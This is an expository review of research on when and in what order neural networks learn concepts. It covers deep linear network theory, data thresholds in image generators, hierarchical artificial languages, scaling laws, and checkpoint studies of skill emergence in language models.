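A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used such networks to study how people acquire concepts. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as the ability to fly. As in the analysis of next-word prediction, the relation between items and properties breaks down into patterns, each with a singular value m. In a small dataset of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the pattern that separates animals from plants has a larger m than those that separate the bird from the fish or the flower from the tree.

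If the weights start near a small value ε, a network with two layers of weights learns a pattern in a time of about

t = (τ/m) ln(m/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. A pattern that is twice as strong takes about half as long. Saxe and colleagues showed that in hierarchical data, broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones. The network therefore learns the difference between animals and plants before the difference between birds and fish. Broad concepts need no special treatment in this theory. They come first because they account for more of the variation in the properties.

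In the theory, a one-layer network learns all the patterns at almost the same time, whereas the one-layer network in the copying task learned size four times as fast as colour. The two findings are consistent because Saxe and colleagues assume that inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. In the copying task, a concept with a stronger signal also has larger inputs, and in a one-layer network that difference alone determines the learning order.

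This helps with a problem in the circle experiments, where lower contrast made both the labels and the pictures more alike. The one-layer formula can't separate the two effects. But according to the deep theory, a two-layer network learns stronger output patterns first even if all the labels are equally distinct. So the signal in the picture could determine the order by itself, at least in a linear network.

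Saxe and colleagues had also found a temporary error. At one stage, their network increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned that salmon are animals but has not yet learned to tell fish from birds. Each pattern develops steadily, and the error arises because the patterns contribute to the prediction with opposite signs. The detour in the copying task instead arises because the weights interfere with one another. Earlier solutions of deep linear networks mostly ruled out this interference by choosing initial weights that let each pattern develop independently.

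### Which assumptions carry the result

The order of learning seems to hold even without linearity, the most obvious assumption. Yang and colleagues repeated the copying task using two-layer networks with nonlinear (ReLU) units. The paths were less regular, but the networks still learned concepts with stronger signals and greater variety first. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same tendency in many solvable models, which learn some components of a task before others.

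Small initial weights matter more for the two-layer result. They give the diagonal entries time to separate before the leaks become large, and a large initial leak can stop a network from ever learning a concept.

The assumption that concepts are independent is harder to justify. The formula requires the average product of any two coordinates to be zero, which holds because each cluster lies on its own axis. The network also has no constant term with which to subtract the average of the data. In the circle data, by contrast, small blue circles are withheld, so every blue circle in the training set is large, and colour and size are correlated. If a network picks up such correlations, it can learn mixtures of colour and size one after another, and a separate rate for each concept no longer describes its progress.

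*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a linear model that learns to remove noise from images. A one-layer denoiser learns a pattern in the images at a rate proportional to n² + λ, where n² is the variance of the added noise and λ is the variance of the data along that pattern. When the noise variance is much larger than the patterns' variances, the denoiser learns them all at about the same rate. In the generated images, however, a pattern with a tenth of another's variance takes roughly ten times as long to appear.

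Convolutional U-Nets did not follow this law, but those in the circle experiments still learned colour and size in the predicted order. This may be because the label enters a U-Net through a small fully connected part, and learning what the label means may follow the linear theory more closely than learning what images look like.

The learning order also depends on the training algorithm. These formulas all assume plain gradient descent, which moves the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer algorithm used by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. Muon makes the independent components of each update about equally large. Under a simplified version of Muon, a deep linear network learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weak ones first because they require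 smaller changes to the weights.

The difference also affected recombination. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using 14 of the 49 possible pairings. With plain gradient descent, the network learned a shared code and translated the unseen pairings correctly. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings equally well but did poorly on the others, though the task is too small to show that models trained with Muon recombine concepts badly in general. The result means that data alone don't determine the order of learning. The circle models used a third algorithm, AdamW, and still learned the stronger concept first.

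### From combined values to combined relations

*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) extends the linear theory to facts that follow from other facts. On a map, for example, one step east and one step north lead to the same place as one diagonal step. The network assigns each place a position and each kind of step a displacement, and it must learn from individual facts that the first two displacements add up to the third. Rydel withheld some of the diagonal steps and tested when the network could infer them.

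The training facts determine a set of rates, much like the a_k in the copying task. Rydel used these rates and the initial weights to calculate when networks would master each of 16 such rules. The median times ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes through the data in one-layer networks, but only from 1,125 to 1,400 in three-layer networks, so adding layers does not always spread out the learning times. At every depth, at least 98.8% of the predictions were within 25 passes of the observed time. For the deeper networks, Rydel had to simulate the equations step by step because there was no simple formula.

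Some rules have a component with a rate of zero, which means that the facts don't fully determine the rule. More training on the same facts can't change this. When Rydel added a single fact that determined the rest of the rule, one-layer networks inferred 77% of the withheld steps and deeper networks inferred all of them. Without that fact, no group of networks inferred more than 11%.

In another experiment, the networks learned two maps separately, then learned one fact that joined them. They could then answer nearly all of 80 questions about routes between the two maps. In 468 of 600 runs, the networks lost at least one fact they had known before, but they recovered in all but one of these runs. Rydel tested only linear networks in artificial worlds where displacements add exactly, and proposes testing on standard collections of real-world facts next.

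## How much data a concept needs

The number of examples a concept requires depends heavily on how often the concept appears and on how deep it lies in the data's hierarchy, meaning how many steps of construction separate it from the pixels or words. The formulas for learning order predict how long a network has to train on a fixed dataset, not how many examples it needs to see. In Rydel's maps, no amount of training made up for a missing fact.

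### Ten blue circles

Okawa and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by varying the number of examples of one class of coloured shapes from 0 to 300. Their standard training set has 5,000 images. The model learns what a change of colour does from large blue circles, and about 10 were enough for it to learn to change colour. In a separate experiment with large red triangles, the model learned to change shape only past a higher threshold.

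The difference fits the idea of concept signal, because turning a red circle blue changes every pixel of the circle, while turning it into a triangle changes only the pixels where the two outlines differ. But two concepts are too few to establish a rule.

Models needed more examples to draw new combinations than to draw the classes in their training data. A model can therefore draw large blue circles before it has seen enough examples to draw a blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues conclude that, as examples accumulate, models memorise first and recombine concepts later. They also suggest that keeping the number of examples of a harmful concept below its threshold might be enough to stop a model from learning it.

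The thresholds probably also depend on the length of training. The network sees few different examples of a rare class and has few occasions to adjust its weights to them. Okawa and colleagues found that when a concept value was rare, the model needed many more training steps to use it in new combinations, even after it drew the training classes perfectly. On the CelebA photographs, which show more women than men, their model learned to draw women sooner. The delay for men was longer for combinations further from the training classes.

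### Counting faces and painters

Repeating this experiment on a large image generator is too expensive. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimate that it would cost about $10 million for a single concept, because the generator has to be trained again for each number of examples. They instead compared different people and painters within each of three trained versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training images are public. They drew up four lists of 400 names each. For every name, they estimated how many training images show the person or the style, generated 1,000 new images, and used a recognition network to score how closely these resembled real ones. They then sorted the names by number of training images and looked for the point where the average score jumps.

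| Names | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

A few hundred images are a tiny share of these datasets, which contain 2.3 billion captioned images for the older versions and 5.85 billion for the newer one. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgement, with a rank correlation of 0.85 when 15 people rated the likeness of 40 celebrities.

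The numbers are rough. The method assumes that the score jumps at some point, so it would probably report a threshold even if likeness improved gradually. It also counts every image equally, although some are less useful than others. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only 6 of them, and the model draws her badly. Verma and colleagues suspect that pictures of several people make it harder to connect a name with a face. This may also explain the lower threshold for politicians, who appear alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities do. Counts can also miss images if a name has more than one spelling. The model draws Thandiwe Newton well, apparently from only 172 images, but the researchers found another 12,177 under "Thandie".

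Verma and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to its different text encoder. They point out that versions 1.1 and 1.5, which share an encoder, have identical thresholds. But those versions also share their training data, so the comparison can't show whether the encoder or the data matters.

### Frequency and new combinations

The results on faces and art styles show how many examples a model needs to learn a single concept value, but not whether it can then combine that value with others. For a large model, the best evidence on combinations comes from *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). CLIP matches images with captions and is not a generative model. In the tests, it has to find the right image for a caption or the right caption for an image.

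Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. From two standard test collections, they selected images whose objects had each appeared in the model's training data, but never in that combination. The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones when finding an image from its caption, and slightly worse when finding a caption from an image.

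Wiedemer and colleagues could predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object appears in 10,000 training images and another in 100, their geometric mean is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000, far below the ordinary average of 5,050. Doubling the frequency of either object raises the geometric mean to about 1,414, which takes 100 more images of the rare object or 10,000 more of the common one. The rare object therefore limits performance, and the researchers recommend that developers balance the number of images per object before collecting more data overall.

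Wiedemer and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a search for two objects can succeed in two independent steps, first finding images with one object and then keeping those that also contain the other. Generating an image is harder, because the model has to produce both objects and place them in the same scene. CLIP may also have trained on pictures of some combinations that were counted as new. An object counted as present only if the caption named it and a recognition program found it in the picture, so a picture of both objects was missed if its caption left one out. The test covers only objects. Wiedemer and colleagues expect similar results for an object with an attribute, such as a yellow strawberry, but are less confident about scenes in which several objects each have their own attributes.

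Performance on a single concept seems to improve gradually as the concept becomes more frequent in the training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares concept frequency with performance for CLIP and for image generators such as Stable Diffusion and GigaGAN. Wiedemer and colleagues summarise the result for CLIP as exponentially more data for linear gains, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data again. This may be compatible with a threshold of a few hundred images, because a score that is close to zero for rare names and then rises slowly with frequency would show both patterns.

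Frequency also can't fully explain recombination. Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models on 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images of four shapes in eight colours. Adding new pairings of shape and colour improved results on withheld pairings more than adding images of pairings already in the training set.

### A language built in levels

Some concepts are hard to learn even though they are present in every example. Every news article has a topic, but no single word always marks it, and two articles on the same topic may share few words. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied such concepts under controlled conditions in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, using an artificial language called the Random Hierarchy Model. Despite its name, it is a set of rules for generating data, not a trained model.

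The language has L levels of hidden symbols above the visible tokens, with v different symbols at each level. To produce a sentence, a program picks one of the v top symbols at random. It replaces this symbol with a string of s symbols from the level below, then does the same for each new symbol until only visible tokens remain. The finished sentence has s^L tokens.

Each hidden symbol has m different strings that can replace it, which Favero and colleagues call synonyms, and the program chooses among them with equal probability. The rules are random but stay fixed after the language is created. The only restriction is that no string can be a synonym of two different symbols, so someone who knows the rules can work back from a sentence to its top symbol.

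Suppose v = 16, s = 2, m = 4 and L = 3. Every sentence has eight tokens, and 16 × 4 = 64 of the 256 possible pairs of tokens are legal. Producing a sentence takes one replacement at the top, two at the next level and four at the lowest, each with four options, so the language has 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 legal sentences. There are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of eight tokens, so about one in 16,000 is legal.

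### Grouping the synonyms

A learner receives only the tokens, but it can infer the hidden symbols from which tokens appear near each other. Suppose the symbol A can become "ck", "pb", "ff" or "nd". Which pair it becomes doesn't affect the rest of the sentence, so all four pairs have the same probabilities of appearing next to any other token. A learner that counts neighbours will find that the four pairs have matching counts and can treat them as one symbol. Word2vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, used a similar principle. It trained a small network to predict the words around a given word, and words with similar neighbours got similar representations.

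Once the learner has replaced each pair of tokens with its hidden symbol, the eight-token sentence becomes a sequence of four symbols. The learner can then count which tokens accompany each pair of these symbols, group the pairs that have matching counts, and move up another level.

The counts become less informative at each level. A high-level symbol affects a distant token only through a series of random replacements, and each extra replacement weakens the correlation between them by a factor of about √m. Favero and colleagues compare the size of this correlation with the chance variation in counts from P training sentences:

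correlation ≈ 1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)), chance variation ≈ 1/√(v²mP)

Here ℓ is the level of the rules to be learned. The correlation stands out once P is large enough to make the two expressions equal, which gives the number of sentences required:

P_ℓ ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1) for levels 2 and above

At the lowest level, however, the learner does not already know any parts of the strings. It has to memorise all vm legal strings, so P₁ ≈ vm. The table applies these formulas to the example and to a version with eight synonyms per symbol.

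| Level | Stretch of text covered | Sentences required | With m = 4 | With m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tokens | vm | 64 | 128 |
| 2 | 4 tokens | vm³ | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 3 | 8 tokens | vm⁴ | 4,096 | 65,536 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios between levels are more informative than the exact numbers. With m = 4, a model trained on 500 sentences should produce legal pairs but join them wrongly. With 2,000 sentences, each half of a sentence it produces should be legal, but the two halves often won't belong together. With somewhat more than 4,096, it should learn the whole language. That is less than 2% of the legal sentences, so nearly every sentence it can then produce is a new combination.

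A fourth level would double the sentence length to 16 tokens and quadruple the data requirement to 16,384. In general, the requirement grows as a power of the sentence length, with exponent log m / log s, which is 2 in this example. A learner that ignored the hidden symbols would have to learn each sentence separately, and the number of sentences grows exponentially with length.

### Do networks learn this way?

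The derivation shows when there is enough data to detect the correlations. Favero and colleagues assume that a network learns a level's rules at that point. They prove a link to training only for one step of gradient descent in a linear model. To test the assumption, they trained diffusion models on different numbers of sentences from the artificial language, generated 1,024 sentences from each model and checked how many followed the rules at each level. The models learned the levels in order from the bottom up, and the amount of data needed for each level grew as predicted. In languages with two levels, the number of training sentences at which half the output followed the top-level rules was roughly proportional to m³. A simple program that grouped strings by their correlations followed the same law.

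The researchers also replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much the network's internal state changed. The models began to follow the rules at a given level at about the time they stopped reacting to synonyms from the level below. This is good evidence that grouping synonyms is part of how they learn, at least in this language.

The network studied by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli learned in the opposite order, with broad distinctions before fine ones. The order differs because the broad concepts in their data had the stronger signal, whereas the top symbol in the Random Hierarchy Model has only a weak influence on each token. An abstract concept is therefore learned late only when its effects on the visible data are weak.

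### Longer coherence in text and photographs

If real data has a similar structure, partly trained models should produce output that makes sense only over short distances, and those distances should grow with training. Favero and colleagues tested this on text with MD4, a diffusion language model that starts with every token hidden and fills them in step by step. They trained a version with about 165 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens, and generated text at intervals during training.

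After 100 million tokens of training, the output was little more than a string of unrelated words, such as "retains highly weapons batch floor despite". After a billion, phrases were mostly grammatical, but sentences rambled. After 10 billion, whole sentences were coherent, although the story made no sense.

Measurements showed the same pattern. Up to about 70 million training tokens, the researchers found no more correlation between tokens in the generated text than chance would produce. With further training, correlations appeared at longer and longer distances. The researchers also measured how well another language model, LLaMA-2-7B, predicted a token in the generated text from the ones before it. More context improved its predictions only up to a certain length, which grew as MD4's training progressed. On real web text, its predictions kept improving slowly as the context grew.

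Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model with about 120 million parameters on 64 × 64 pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared generated and real images at different depths of the classifier ResNet-18, whose early layers respond to small local features and later layers to larger, more abstract ones. The difference between generated and real images stopped shrinking first in the early layers, then in progressively deeper ones.

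In the pictures, textures appeared first, then broad regions of colour, then well-defined parts of objects, so development didn't go strictly from small to large. This fits the rule that signal determines the order, because a large patch of colour affects many pixels without being abstract.

Both tests are qualitative and confirm only that coherence spreads as training continues. They can't check the formula for the sample requirement, because nobody knows the number of synonyms or levels in web text. Any learner that finds strong nearby correlations before weak distant ones would produce the same pattern, whether or not the data has hidden symbols. In the text experiment, the model also went through the data only once, so the number of training steps increased together with the number of examples.

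### Is real language tree-like enough?

Sentences in the Random Hierarchy Model have perfectly regular tree structures. Real sentences vary in length and structure, and their words can depend on each other across several clauses. Some of the arguments that trees are still a good approximation are indirect. In his thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) uses the tree model to predict an abrupt change during diffusion, which he and his co-workers then found in image and text models. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) compares randomly generated grammars with real languages on how word frequency falls with rank and how vocabulary grows with text length. He can choose the grammars' parameters to match real languages, but this is weak support because much simpler processes can produce similar word counts.

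Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What's in a Tree?*. They built language models called tree-grams, which combine the codes of neighbouring tokens, then combine the results, and so on up a tree. Unlike the Random Hierarchy Model, a tree-gram learns its hidden symbols from text. They trained tree-grams on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and compared the tree-grams' predictions with the best achievable, which they estimated from several kinds of large neural network.

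With up to about eight tokens of text, tree-grams came close to this limit. They also did better than shallow versions of the transformer (the usual type of network for language models) with the same number of parameters. With longer contexts, up to the maximum of 32 tokens, they fell behind deep transformers. Das and colleagues point out that better training methods might close this gap, so the gap doesn't prove that longer stretches of text lack a tree structure. A tree-gram with large enough codes could represent almost any relation among a few tokens, so success on short stretches doesn't prove that language has a tree structure.

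Das and colleagues then gave the tree-grams a range of tree shapes to select from and found that removing up to 95% of the shapes caused hardly any loss. Grammatical trees differ in shape from sentence to sentence, so the trees in these models probably don't correspond closely to them.

The Random Hierarchy Model also makes every rule equally common, whereas in real text a few constructions are very common and most are rare. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) therefore combines hierarchy and uneven frequency in one kind of grammar. A real concept can be both rare and deep.

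It may be possible to predict data requirements without assuming a tree at all. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, keep the comparison between correlation and chance variation but measure the correlations directly in text. They find that the strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β), with β ≈ 0.88 in TinyStories and 0.94 in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Chance variation falls as 1/√P, where P is now the number of training tokens. The greatest distance at which a model can use a token is then

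n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

To double this distance, a model needs 3.4 times as much text in TinyStories and 3.7 times as much in WikiText. These are close to the factor of four in the artificial example, but only by coincidence, because the match depends on the choice of m and s.

Cagnetta and colleagues also calculated how fast the models' error should fall, using β and a second measured number that describes how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more context. They predicted that the avoidable part of the loss would be proportional to P^(−0.185) for TinyStories and P^(−0.141) for WikiText, so ten times as much text should reduce it by about 35% and 28% respectively. Transformers similar to GPT-2 and LLaMA, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, followed these predictions well, even though none of the numbers had been fitted to the models' learning curves.

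A smooth curve like this would not be enough to support the explanation. *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* reports similar curves for transformers trained on random walks through a network of points, even when the correlations in the data don't follow a power law. The agreement between the predicted and measured exponents is stronger evidence, but it extends only to distances of a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once, and it is still unknown whether the same law determines how much data they need for concepts that span a whole document.

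## Which concepts language models acquire, and when

Most of the results so far come from small networks that researchers trained on data they controlled. Training a large language model many times costs too much, so researchers study its checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text). They test each checkpoint in turn to see when the model can first do a task.

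Language models acquire skills in a fairly regular order in these tests. They may learn a skill sooner if it appears more often in the training data. They may also need simple skills before they can learn those built from them, or may learn broad categories more easily than how particular words are used. Chance also affects the order, because training starts from random weights.

### Frequency

Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple account based on frequency in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. As Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, a model's ability consists of many separate skills, or quanta, which it learns in the order that lowers the loss fastest. Skill frequencies follow a power law, so a few skills come up constantly and most are rare.

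Suppose the k-th most common skill matters in a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), and every skill saves the same amount of loss whenever it matters. After a model has learned n skills, the loss it could still avoid is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ≈ n^−α/α

With α = 1, a model has to learn ten times as many skills to cut this loss to a tenth. The loss curve is smooth even if the model learns each skill suddenly, because a single rare skill hardly changes the total loss, so it can't show when a model learned a particular concept.

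Liu and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the theory of quanta. Researchers have to look for the quanta after training, and those they find often aren't skills a person would recognise. The theory also treats skills as independent, so researchers can't use it to work out whether a model has to learn one before another.

The frequency of an individual fact in the training text is a good predictor of whether a language model will recall it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six checkpoints of the language model OLMo, from step 5,000 to step 400,000. The probability of recall rises roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relation appears early and strengthens as training continues.

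Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found no such relation for more abstract concepts. They tested 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One language model labelled texts according to a criterion, and a second had to work out the criterion from the labels. Using 14 finished models, they fitted a curve for each criterion showing how the score rises with a model's general ability. They called the curve's midpoint the criterion's onset, and compared it with how often the words in the criterion's name occur in Dolma, a large public collection of text. The rank correlation was 0.033 (confidence interval −0.022 to 0.088), whereas it would be clearly negative if common concepts came first. "Active voice", for example, had a very common name but a late onset.

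This result rules out predicting an abstract concept's onset from how often its name appears, but it doesn't refute the frequency account of pretraining. Onset here is a level of ability across finished models, and a concept that requires a more capable model isn't necessarily learned late in a single model's training. The name count is also a poor measure of how often a concept matters, since a story can have a coherent invented world without mentioning "worldbuilding", whereas a text can hardly state a fact about Kabul without naming it. Spangher and colleagues call name frequency a coarse proxy, and Dolma is only a substitute for the models' actual training text.

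They also looked for concepts that models might never master. For 65 of the 1,270 criteria, scores levelled off below the models' scores on simple rules that a program can check. Many of these criteria, such as a community's in-jokes, depend on social groups or the writer's identity. GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models, did not score above that level on any of the 65. However, the test measured agreement with the older models, and GPT-5.6 agreed with them less even on simple rules that it applied more accurately.

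The figure of 65 also depends on how general ability is measured, and other measures gave values from 12 to 273. In humour, some scores had levelled off partly because of the texts used. When Spangher and colleagues replaced short Reddit jokes with longer published pieces, scores improved on the criteria that had levelled off but not on similar criteria that hadn't. A model has little chance of recognising a parody, or a persona that runs through a writer's work, from a one-line joke.

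### Skills built from other skills

Liu and colleagues wrote 91 short tasks to test whether models learn simple skills before the tasks that combine them. Of these, 53 are simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or changing lowercase letters to capitals. Others cover translation, facts, logic and arithmetic. The remaining 38 are composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers made these by chaining simple steps, so they know which skills each one requires.

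They tested models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each within the first trillion tokens of training. The emergence time of task τ in model m is

t*_τ(m) = the first checkpoint at which accuracy on τ exceeds θ

where θ is a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis. Models generally learned to copy text and resolve simple pronouns first. Next came changing between capitals and small letters, then plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and many of the composites.

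Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models acquired concepts ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. It was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, which are the same size but trained on very different text. Amber trained mostly on natural language, and Crystal on much more code. This similarity is a little hard to explain if the order depends on how often concepts appear in the training data, although any two large collections of English text share most of their common patterns.

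The agreement depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 36 pairs with other definitions.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 |

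Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak model whose best score is very low can quickly reach 80% of that score without having learned the task. But the time at which a model reaches a fixed threshold depends on how well it eventually does the task as well as on when it learns it. Liu and colleagues also group all the tasks that a model never masters at the end of its order. This raises the correlation between two models that fail on the same tasks, so part of the 0.81 correlation is probably due to the same tasks being hard for different models.

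In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in three. Those three all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task gives the model a whole sentence, whereas the composites give it a single word, so the simple version may have been harder.

Even the 54 cases don't show that a model needs the simple skill to learn the composite. If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. The composite therefore reaches 80% accuracy later than its parts, whether or not they helped the model learn it. Frequency also predicts this order, because few texts contain "GNINNUR", the answer to a task that combines the "-ing" form with capitals and reversal.

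An experiment that changes what the model learns first would be better evidence. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) taught trained models facts about invented concepts. Models that first learned which concepts are kinds of others later did 63.74% better at learning synonyms and antonyms. Learning one kind of knowledge can evidently help a model learn another, but this result doesn't show that the first is a prerequisite for the second.

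### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a composite's learning curve could be predicted without testing the composite at each checkpoint. They gave the model worked examples of a task, recorded its internal state just before each correct answer, and averaged these states. The result is the task's function vector, v. The similarity between tasks i and j is

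K(v_i, v_j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖²/2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The predicted accuracy on the composite is a weighted sum of the accuracies on other tasks at the same point in training. A method called kernel ridge regression sets the weights from these similarities.

Across 26 composites, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Predicted accuracy was off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points. For OLMo-2 7B, the squared correlation was 0.99 for translating French into English in capitals, but only 0.51 for the reverse direction.

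When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error rose by 13.5 points. The squared correlations fell much less, and for two models they rose. Squared correlation only compares the shapes of two curves, so performance on simple tasks reveals a lot about when a composite improves but much less about how good the model becomes at it. Including other composites helps the prediction partly because some are nearly the same as the one being predicted, such as "French to English in capitals" and "French to English in small letters".

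The method also needs correct answers to compute a function vector, so it can't predict a skill that a model doesn't yet have at all. It is more useful for reconstructing how a model learned a skill than for warning developers before it does.

### Verb classes before individual verbs

Some linguists think children learn general grammatical categories of words early, while others think they first memorise particular phrases and generalise from them later. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested which account fits GPT-2 small, using 450 checkpoints from its training on web text.

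They compared verbs that take the same preposition but different kinds of noun. After "gave … to the", the next noun is usually a recipient, such as "public" or "family", whereas after "went to the" it is usually a place, such as "airport". For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many sentences. They then measured how much these averages differed between verbs, using a quantity that is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

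Verbs like "give" separated from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before verbs within either group began to differ. With "speak" and "spray", which represent two classes that take "with", the classes began to separate at the same time as the verbs within them. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until the end of training. If the model had memorised verbs one by one, "give" and "sell" would have diverged early and become similar only later. Individual differences did come first in a simple memoriser that Jian and Manning built, which only counted the words that occurred near each verb.

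The contrast probably arises because verbs share the network's weights. Every sentence with "sell" or "grant" can also improve the predictions for "give", so training provides much more evidence about the class than about any one verb. If so, networks learn abstract classes early partly because examples of them are more frequent. Deep linear networks similarly learn the difference between animals and plants early.

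Some abstractions come later, though. The model learned which verbs take an object (*transitivity*) within the first 100 training steps, then the verb classes, and finally relative clauses. In "the person that Optimus spoke with", the model has to recognise that "the person" already fills the place after "with". It did so at step 950 for the median verb of the "speak" class and at step 1,900 for the median verb of the "give" class. The order was the same in all three training runs.

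Jian and Manning acknowledge that the order could reflect how common the constructions are. The distance between related words could also matter. Transitivity depends mainly on the verb just before the prediction, whereas a relative clause links words several positions apart, and the theory of hierarchical data predicts that such links take more examples to learn. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these causes, and it covered only one small model of English.

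### The same skill at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size. In one task, the model sees a list of numbers, then the beginning of the same list again, and has to continue it. They count the skill as emerged at the first checkpoint where the model gives the correct token the highest probability.

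When models learned the task varied a lot between runs of the same size, and some of the smallest models never learned it. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, and larger models did so earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Since examples of the skill were equally common in every run, their frequency can't explain the differences in timing.

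The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention. Each attention head in a language model of this type assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine which information the head passes on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated its weight on the previous token and another on the token to copy, and together these patterns let the model solve the task.

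To test whether attention was the cause, Baherwani and colleagues recorded each attention head's pattern just after the jump and inserted it into the checkpoint just before the jump, one head at a time. They then inserted the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect together. This recovered most of the missing performance, although all the other weights came from the earlier checkpoint. They found the same with two other kinds of pattern and with sentences where the model must work out who received something.

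So attention was the last part missing, since the rest of the network could already use the information once it arrived. But the earlier checkpoint usually came only 1,000 steps before the later one, so an insertion there can't show what had limited the model during the preceding tens of thousands of steps. Choosing heads by their effect on the same prompt also makes a large result more likely.

Real text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues made an artificial task that has one. The model receives 16 random bits and has to compute 16 more. Each new bit is 0 if the sum of three particular input bits is even and 1 if it is odd. The output is Ax mod 2, where x is the input and each row of the matrix A selects three bits. The model has to find the right three of the 16 input bits for each output bit.

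The loss fell in sudden steps, and at each step the model learned one row. Biasing the attention heads towards the correct bits made the model learn the task smoothly and almost at once. As the input got longer, the model could still learn patterns that selected very few or nearly all of the bits, but patterns in between became harder, and with 32 bits it didn't learn them at all. Once the heads had a minimum size, adding more heads helped more than making each one larger. This may be why larger language models acquire such skills sooner, since they have more heads that could find a useful pattern.

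### A stable order with random timing

The regular order across models is compatible with random timing within one kind of model, because random timing rarely reorders skills unless their typical learning times are close. Suppose the time at which a model learns each skill varies randomly by about half a doubling of training, independently for each skill. Two skills whose typical times differ tenfold would then almost never swap order, while two whose typical times differ by half a doubling would swap in about one run out of four.

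Jian and Manning's three constructions emerged at very different times, and in the same order in every run. In the artificial bit task, the rows are equally common and about equally difficult, and different runs learned them in different orders. Liu and colleagues' mean correlation of 0.81 also leaves room for chance to affect the order. If emergence times roughly follow a bell curve, nearly one in five pairs of tasks would emerge in opposite orders in two models.

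If one skill were a true prerequisite for another, it would emerge first in every run, however late both emerged. A model can't learn a task that requires copying until it has learned the attention pattern for copying, so a delay in learning the pattern also delays the task.

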